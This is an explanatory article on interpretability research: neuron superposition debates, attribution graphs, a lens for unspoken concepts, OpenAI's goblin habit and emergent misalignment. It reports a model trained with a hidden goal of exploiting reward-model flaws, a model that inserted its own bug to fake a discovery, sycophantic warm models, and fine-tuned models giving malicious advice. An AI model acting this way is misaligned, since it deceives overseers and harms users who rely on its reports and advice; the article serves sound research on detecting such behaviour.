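Cammarata, who helped introduce the cat and car neuron, now argues that neurons are readable as they are, which would make all of this unnecessary. He works at Goodfire, a startup whose business is interpreting AI models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay dated October 15, 2026, he argues that he and his colleagues misread the main evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

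After years of looking at the images that activated neuron 4e:55, he asked what single thing it might be detecting and almost at once saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's.

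A clever person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a V shape that fitted only cats and cars would be weak evidence. The pool table and the train make the claim much stronger, because nobody would have expected them from the old description. A complete account would also have to cover the cat legs. According to Head Topics, Cammarata clarified in an October 30 revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. The old and new accounts therefore largely match on which pictures activate the neuron, but differ on whether the grouping is arbitrary. If it isn't, someone tracing how the model reached an answer can treat the neuron's activation as evidence of a V shape, which later layers might combine with evidence of fur to recognise a cat.

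Cammarata also withdraws an argument about how the network uses such neurons. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a good objection, since superposition was useful in the worked example only because a later step could tell the three features apart. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second case.

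Cammarata's evidence from retraining may be more important. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300, and he says the smallest versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If networks combined unrelated things when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures. These results count against superposition in these networks, if other researchers agree with him about which neurons are easy to interpret.

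Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had two unrelated meanings, although each step was small.

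Other apparent mixtures turn out to be the observer's mistake. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to Bengali text and encoded web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr".

### How many neurons have one meaning

GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of them, or roughly 5,200, as interpretable by what he calls its most generous measure. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times.

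The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the figure by only about four percentage points either way. But the two percentages measure different things. In the 2023 project, an AI model wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it. A neuron counted only if the predictions were good. The new figure counts neurons with one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description predicts its activations badly. It can also have a simple meaning that the AI models of 2023 were too weak to identify.

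GPT-2 XL's weights have not changed since 2023, so the whole difference in this comparison must come from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has yet determined how much each contributed. To whatever extent better tools explain the difference, Cammarata is right that some of the apparent mess came from how researchers were looking at the model.

For a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. If such poles were distributed at random, only 81% of neurons would have two of them. Comparing the 90% with the 1.7%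 is even more misleading, because the two figures come from different models and use different standards. thezvi, who considers the essay a solid and meaningful contribution, makes the same criticism of that comparison.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

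Cammarata concedes part of this. In a note to the essay, he says the percentage depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general and to the steam engines of the period, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is one meaning. He thinks the answer matters less than why things share a neuron, because related meanings can be described together and arbitrary ones can't. This seems right about whether researchers can study neurons directly. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm, because an unexpected second meaning causes false alarms even if it is closely related to the first.

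A better standard is whether a description lets someone predict what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the Qwen model's predictions. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

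The last test is impressive, because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations. The 95% is less so. It comes from comparing passages that activate the neuron with random text, and since most random text has nothing to do with Colorado, a description as vague as "American places" might do well on a neuron for Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also make a weaker claim than the essay's title. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a typical neuron's important activations have a small number of functions that a short description can cover. (One of their Colorado neurons occasionally responds to tornadoes.)

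### Where superposition may remain

Neurons could be free of superposition even if it is common elsewhere in the network. A language model also keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in this list but not in the neurons.

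One of Linsefors's reasons is that the list needs compression much more. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons all add their output to a list of only 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' outputs must overlap unless nearly all of the neurons write the same few things. Another reason is that if features overlapped at every stage, the interference would build up into too much noise. She also cites a different Goodfire method, which divides the neuron layers into working components and finds fewer components than neurons, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more.

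If she is right, sparse autoencoders can still be useful even if Cammarata's conclusion about neurons is correct, because researchers often apply them to the residual stream. Bushnaq's estimate of the damage they cause was for autoencoders applied there.

### Whether the parts explain the whole

Nanda's other objection is that neurons act in combination, so even a perfect description of each one might not explain a model's answer. Hindustan Times reports his deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active.

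Suppose a later neuron adds the activations of the pointed-object neuron and the sock neuron, subtracts 1.5, and replaces any negative result with zero. If only one of them is active, at 1, the result is −0.5, so the later neuron stays at zero. If both are active at 1, the result is 0.5. Someone who knew only that the two earlier neurons meant "pointed" and "sock" would need to look at the weights to predict this, or to know what the later neuron does with the result.

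Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire study which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. This is easy to follow with three neurons, but a model uses many more. When they set weak activations in the Qwen model to zero, they found that removing 92.2% of the activations they tested on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that only a small share of neurons matters for each token, but in a large model that share can still be many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group called inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 for each token and the largest about 286,000, though the largest needs a smaller share of its total. For the Qwen model, inneratom-ai found that the share was 12% rather than 7.8% after including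 neurons that Goodfire had left out and ranking them all together.

Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear label, the explanation of a single token would still be a list as long as a novel, and about 41 billion pairs of neurons might interact. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure is consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of understanding what a network does with it.

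Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each solved clue narrows the possibilities for the others. He also thinks larger models are easier to understand in one respect, because their neurons are more specialised. He calls the hope that this will be most of what researchers need "highly speculative", and it still is. To explain a single answer from a model, researchers draw attribution graphs to try to isolate only the interactions that affected it.

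## How a model gets from one topic to another within an answer

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and how strongly, as a model produced one token. This makes it suitable for studying a change of topic, because a model writes one token at a time and a new topic therefore enters an answer at a particular word. To explain that word, researchers need to know which features were active, what activated them, and whether altering one of them changes the word. They also have to consider whether the model could have reached the same word by another route. They can't rely on the model's own explanation, because it may describe a method the model did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it explained how it had added two numbers.

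### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known trace, Lindsey and colleagues gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin". A person would probably first identify the state as Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and then recall its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have been trained on so many similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" lead directly to "Austin".

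The graph contained groups of features for Dallas, Texas and capitals. It also contained groups that the researchers labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin" because they make those words more likely to come next. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin". Another ran from the word "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin", so the answer depended on both the place and the kind of thing needed to complete the sentence.

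The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly changed the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

In their most convincing test, the researchers replaced Dallas in the sentence with Oakland, which is in California, and noted which features took over the role of the Texas features. Then they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the sentence. If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, it would have stayed the same. The researchers also tried other places, and found that they had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was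 not an American state.

But the model doesn't rely only on the two-step route. The Dallas features also had direct positive connections to "Austin", with no Texas in between, so the model seems to have worked out the answer and remembered it at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work in almost every prompt they studied. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path leads from his name to basketball, while another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. In the swap experiment, the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, which is a stronger change than switching them off, and added California features that would not normally have been there. The experiment therefore proves that the step through the state can determine the answer, but not how much that step contributed when nobody was interfering.

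### How researchers build the graph

The method comes from a companion paper. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by replacing the model's neurons with a more readable substitute. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it learns to produce the output that a layer of neurons would have produced from them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the neuron output of that layer and every later one:

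features at a layer = threshold(reading weights × residual stream at that layer)

predicted neuron output at a layer = sum of (writing weights × features) over that layer and all earlier ones

The threshold sets small values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a substitute with 30 million features.

The largest substitute built for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong and easy ones that it predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the 50% does not measure accuracy on ordinary text.

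A substitute that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, measure what the substitute gets wrong at every layer and token, and add the difference back as error terms. They also copy the original run's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. After these corrections, the substitute reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt. The exact match is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because adding back the errors would make even a poor substitute match.

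With those corrections in place, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product, the activation of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection between them. Adding up all the influences on a feature gives its activation, provided the total is above the threshold. Suppose the influences on a single "say Austin" feature were as follows:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
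|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Say a capital | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dallas, directly | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error term | | | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.9 |

If the threshold is 1, the feature is active at 1.9. Texas contributes 1.2 of that, or about 63%. Without Texas, the total falls to 0.7, below the threshold, and the feature switches off completely. Without the direct influence from Dallas, it would still be active at 1.7. The size of an arrow in the graph therefore doesn't always predict what happens when researchers remove its source, which is one reason they also need to run the experiment.

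A complete graph is far too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm to keep only the features and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other features. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

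People then group the remaining features by hand. In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough. The box marked "Texas" in the Dallas diagram is also a group that somebody put together by hand. One of its features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

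In the last step, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph. They fixed their labels and groups before making these measurements, so they could not adjust a label to fit a result. Some of the agreement is still automatic, because they hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the effects have to match the direct arrows. They therefore give the most weight to changes in what the model writes, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

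### A word chosen before its line begins

In the Dallas case, the model took the unspoken step while computing the next word. In a rhyming couplet, it has to connect words a whole line apart. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected that it had improvised, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

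The graph showed that, at the line break before the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, since a comparison is a natural way to introduce a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

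Researchers repeated the experiment on 25 other poems, activating the features for either "rabbit" or "green". In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the chosen word. One poem began with moonlight, and its second line originally ended in "the peaceful night". With the "rabbit" features active, the model instead described light on the path of "a lone white rabbit". In the first poem tested, the intervention changed the ending only when applied at the line break token.

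The researchers call this planning. The evidence supports the specific claim that features for a word can be active well before the model writes it and can shape the words that lead up to it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute may have lacked features for the words in the other poems, or the model may not always work this way.

The couplet implies that the cause of a change of subject may lie several words before the new subject appears, at a point where nothing in the text indicates it. Lindsey and colleagues noticed in several other cases that the model stored important information at line breaks and punctuation marks.

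### From law schools to the emergency services

The Texas and rabbit examples both involve sensible connections, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced a change of subject that would puzzle a reader. It occurred in a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fictional documents in the training data described these flaws. One was that reward models supposedly gave higher scores to answers about law that told the user to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number.

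When a user asked this model for the top law schools, it listed five, praised their teaching, and then reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. The researchers had the model write the ending 50 times from the same point. It mentioned 9-1-1 in 42% of the endings and urged the user to vote in 56%. Urging the user to vote matched another of the supposed flaws.

The researchers drew a graph for the first word of the new paragraph. Features for the reward-model flaws and features for law together activated features that promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", as well as features for reporting to the authorities and taking part in elections. When the researchers suppressed the features for the flaws, mentions of 9-1-1 fell to 6% and appeals to vote fell to zero.

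Together, the two unrelated endings had made up 98% of the answers, so this is strong evidence about what caused the change of subject. It also explains why the model turned to those particular subjects. But this case was easier than most because the researchers knew the model's hidden goal and could look for features connected with it. Someone trying to find out why an ordinary chatbot changed the subject doesn't have that information.

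### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is the closest the method has to a success rate, and it rests on the researchers' own judgement about prompts they chose. Their published cases all come from the successful quarter, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

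The error terms are one source of failure. They contain whatever the substitute could not reproduce, and they have no readable meaning. They also have no incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information passed from one token to another, but not why the model drew on that token. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention, which their method doesn't explain. Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The crucial step from "small" to "large" seemed to work by changing where the model attended, so the graph could not show it. This limitation is serious for questions about changes of subject, because people often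 want to know why the model went back to one earlier passage and not another.

The work is also slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only a few dozen words. Each graph explains one token, so an answer of 500 tokens would take 1,500 hours at three hours each, or about 37 working weeks. Explaining one change of subject wouldn't require a graph for every token. Someone could begin with the word where the change happens, but as the couplet showed, the explanation may lead to an earlier token.

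Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, but Anthropic has since made tracing tools open source. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published replications and extensions of the work.

### Concepts that the model does not write down

In July 2026 Anthropic published a less resource-intensive way to look for unspoken steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many brain systems can use it at once. The researchers claim that a small set of activation patterns, each tied to a word, carries the concepts a model is working with, and that many parts of the network use these patterns.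 They take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

They find the patterns with a tool called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the activations in the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these rates over 1,000 passages of text to get a single table, J. To read the activations from a new prompt, they then compute:

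word scores = output weights × J × activations

(The full formula also rescales the numbers before applying the output weights, which the model uses to turn last-layer activations into scores for tokens.) The result is a ranked list of the words that these activations tend to make the model write, either now or later. The averaging picks out what the activations generally lead to, whereas the rates from a single prompt would also reflect how the model was using them in that prompt.

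One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

This experiment repeats the Dallas one, but the researchers also counted how often it worked. On 50 two-step questions, exchanging the middle step made the matching new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested another explanation, that the "spider" pattern already contains a trace of "8" and the exchange just replaced one answer with another. If so, exchanging the middle steps should take effect at the same depth in the network as exchanging the answers. It took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses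 the animal before it has computed the number.

Anthropic's published summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes another experiment, in which exchanging "France" for "China" correctly changed all four answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The full paper gives a less favorable picture, with such exchanges succeeding in only 76 of 192 trials (40%) across countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised that to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its patterns for them may not match the ones the lens detects.

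The lens can also show several steps in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. The lens also confirmed the finding about rhymes. After a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

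### What happens when the subject changes

The researchers used lists of words to watch one subject replace another. While a list contained animals, the lens soon showed animal words in general, including many that hadn't yet appeared. When the list switched to colours, colours dominated the readings after a single colour word, and most of the animals disappeared. In longer lists, with 20 words from each category, the old category cleared within a few words of each switch. Words from a category stayed in the readings for as long as the list stayed in that category, so they disappeared because the subject changed, not because time had passed.

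This shows how quickly a model's internal state can follow a change of subject, but the researchers wrote the lists, so it doesn't show the model changing the subject itself. A model can also return to a subject that has dropped out of the readings, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier token. The researchers identified a small set of attention heads, the separate units that do this retrieval, which seem to specialise in carrying these word patterns between tokens. When they switched off the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the leading words in the lens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads.

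Because the lens needs only one multiplication per layer once J is known, researchers can use it throughout a long session. In one session, they asked Opus 4.6 to find a bug in a piece of software. When the model failed to find one, it inserted its own so that it could report a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word related to deception appeared in the text. This suggests that the method can locate where a model changes course in text much longer than a couplet.

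But a lens reading alone can mislead. In one experiment with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to continue the passage or answer questions about it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model was using the language in both tasks, but only its answer about the author depended on the pattern the lens had found.

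The model seems to produce much ordinary text without using these patterns, which account for less than a tenth of the variation in its activations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest at every token across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while most predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Performance on mathematics problems also dropped less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written text held steps it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. So if a model changes subject out of verbal habit, the lens may show nothing that explains the change.

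The researchers acknowledge other limits of the lens. It finds only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads) shows up as two separate words. Some of its lists make no sense to anyone, and none show how their items are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or to several.

The researchers also don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the list, though the task makes a difference. Numbers appeared in the lens when they asked the model how many characters were in a line, but not when it only had to continue the text with lines of the same length, even though it broke the lines in roughly the right place. So when a model changes the subject for no clear reason, the lens may show when the new concept appears but not why. Researchers would at least know which token is worth the hours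 of work that an attribution graph requires.

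## How a habit learned on one topic spreads to others

Attribution graphs and lens readings explain single answers. When a model brings up the same odd subject in thousands of conversations, its developers also want to know what taught it the habit. They need both a mechanism explanation of how the finished model computes an output and a training explanation of which data or rewards caused the habit. Researchers can test a training explanation by retraining the model without the suspected data or reward.

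A developer can know how a model computes an answer without knowing what in its training taught it to do so, or the other way around. Anthropic's researchers showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku could name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas and then Austin, but they did not show which training texts had taught it to do this. When OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, it found a cause in the training but reported nothing about the computation inside the model.

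### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

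Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which placed an instruction before the conversation. The Nerdy instruction asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

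If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 0.08 each, and the other 97,500 would contain 100, or about 0.001 each. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. The totals here are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on them.

Some of this could come from the instruction, which asked for playful language, or from users, since people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than most. But mentions seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare answers from reinforcement learning (reward-based training) that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy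 personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins are just more relevant to some tasks. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because an answer that contains it probably has more jokes too. OpenAI could have isolated that effect by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. The lack of such a test matters less because training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

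That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of the mentions were in other answers. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that the rate of mentions without the Nerdy instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. If the Nerdy rate doubled from 4% to 8%, for example, a rate of 0.05% without the instruction would have risen to about 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to other answers.

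OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then spread the habit further. Some of the playful answers that earned rewards contained creatures, so the model wrote about creatures more often. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is shown, and this made creatures even more likely. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search confirms that the training examples included these creatures, but it doesn't show how much of the rise they caused.

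OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. In Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

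### What the investigation left unexplained

There is very strong evidence that goblins were concentrated in Nerdy answers, and good evidence that a reward favoured them. It is less certain that the habit spread from there to ordinary answers, and OpenAI's wording, that the evidence "suggests" transfer, is about right. Mentions would also have risen together in both kinds of answer if something else in training had encouraged creatures everywhere. Training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without, would show whether the reward caused the rise in ordinary answers, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

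A habit *could* spread this way because ChatGPT used the same weights with or without a personality. Each personality was a piece of text placed before the conversation. Adjusting the weights to make "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy instruction can therefore make it more likely everywhere.

The training explanation doesn't show why the habit spread as far as it did, or why an ordinary answer mentions a goblin at one point and not another. The model may have a feature for playful explanation that is active in both settings and that training connected to creatures, or it may have learned about creatures and metaphors without any such link. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by suppressing features and counting how often goblins appear. The training explanation was enough for OpenAI's immediate purpose, because the company could remove a reward and filter some data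 without knowing the answer.

Training a model in one style can also affect more than its vocabulary. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. On consequential tasks, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

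### Insecure code and advice about husbands

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much stranger example of a habit spreading between subjects, which they named emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other finished models, meaning they trained them a little further on a small dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw.

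The researchers then asked the models about other topics. When a user said they had "had enough of my husband", a model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. On a selection of questions, 20% of the answers were clearly misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to human values, compared with 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never answered like this without the extra training.

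*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The second control is the most informative, because it shows that flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples gives flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

Betley's team also compared their models with ones fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The models trained on code gave malicious answers to harmless questions, such as "What's your wish?", much more often. So the training had done more than make them less likely to refuse. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told Quanta Magazine, "We don't think we have a full explanation of why this happens".

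### Whether the model has learned to play a villain

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) soon proposed a mechanism. The researchers first reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents.

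To find out what that was, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became malicious. Ten features had this effect. Strengthening the most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

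On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the nasty ones. This would explain why fine-tuning on bad answers about code also affects advice about husbands, since a nasty character would behave that way on any subject.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to connect this mechanism to its origin in training. In four open-weight models, fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while fine-tuning on good advice almost never did. Strengthening a single feature in one model, without any harmful fine-tuning, raised the rate to 62%. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect, so the increase isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

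They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination, as the persona account predicts. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on those documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned, though they did when an AI had turned the same content into questions and answers. The web documents were also a stand-in for the four models' actual training text, which the developers have not disclosed. It is therefore still uncertain where the models acquired the harmful features.

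Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found that format matters. The same content produced 52.5% less misalignment on average when they presented it as code rather than as conversation. They argue that talk of an evil persona obscures the ordinary fact that training has its strongest effects on inputs similar to the training data.

To measure similarity, the researchers recorded the original model's activations for 822 questions and calculated how far each question's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the closest questions drew the most malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The −0.73 comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer gave the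 best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. The pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how a model would behave afterwards.

Other researchers had reported that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues' best evidence against one universal mechanism comes from extracting such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removing it from a version of the same model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction cut them to 1.3%.

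Their evidence against personas is weaker. They told unmodified models to act evil and found that malice no longer depended on distance, with an average correlation of −0.08. But individual results ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of the four models the evil instruction produced about the same correlation as fine-tuning had. Both accounts can also be partly right. Fine-tuning might strengthen a nasty character that then appears mainly on questions resembling the training data.

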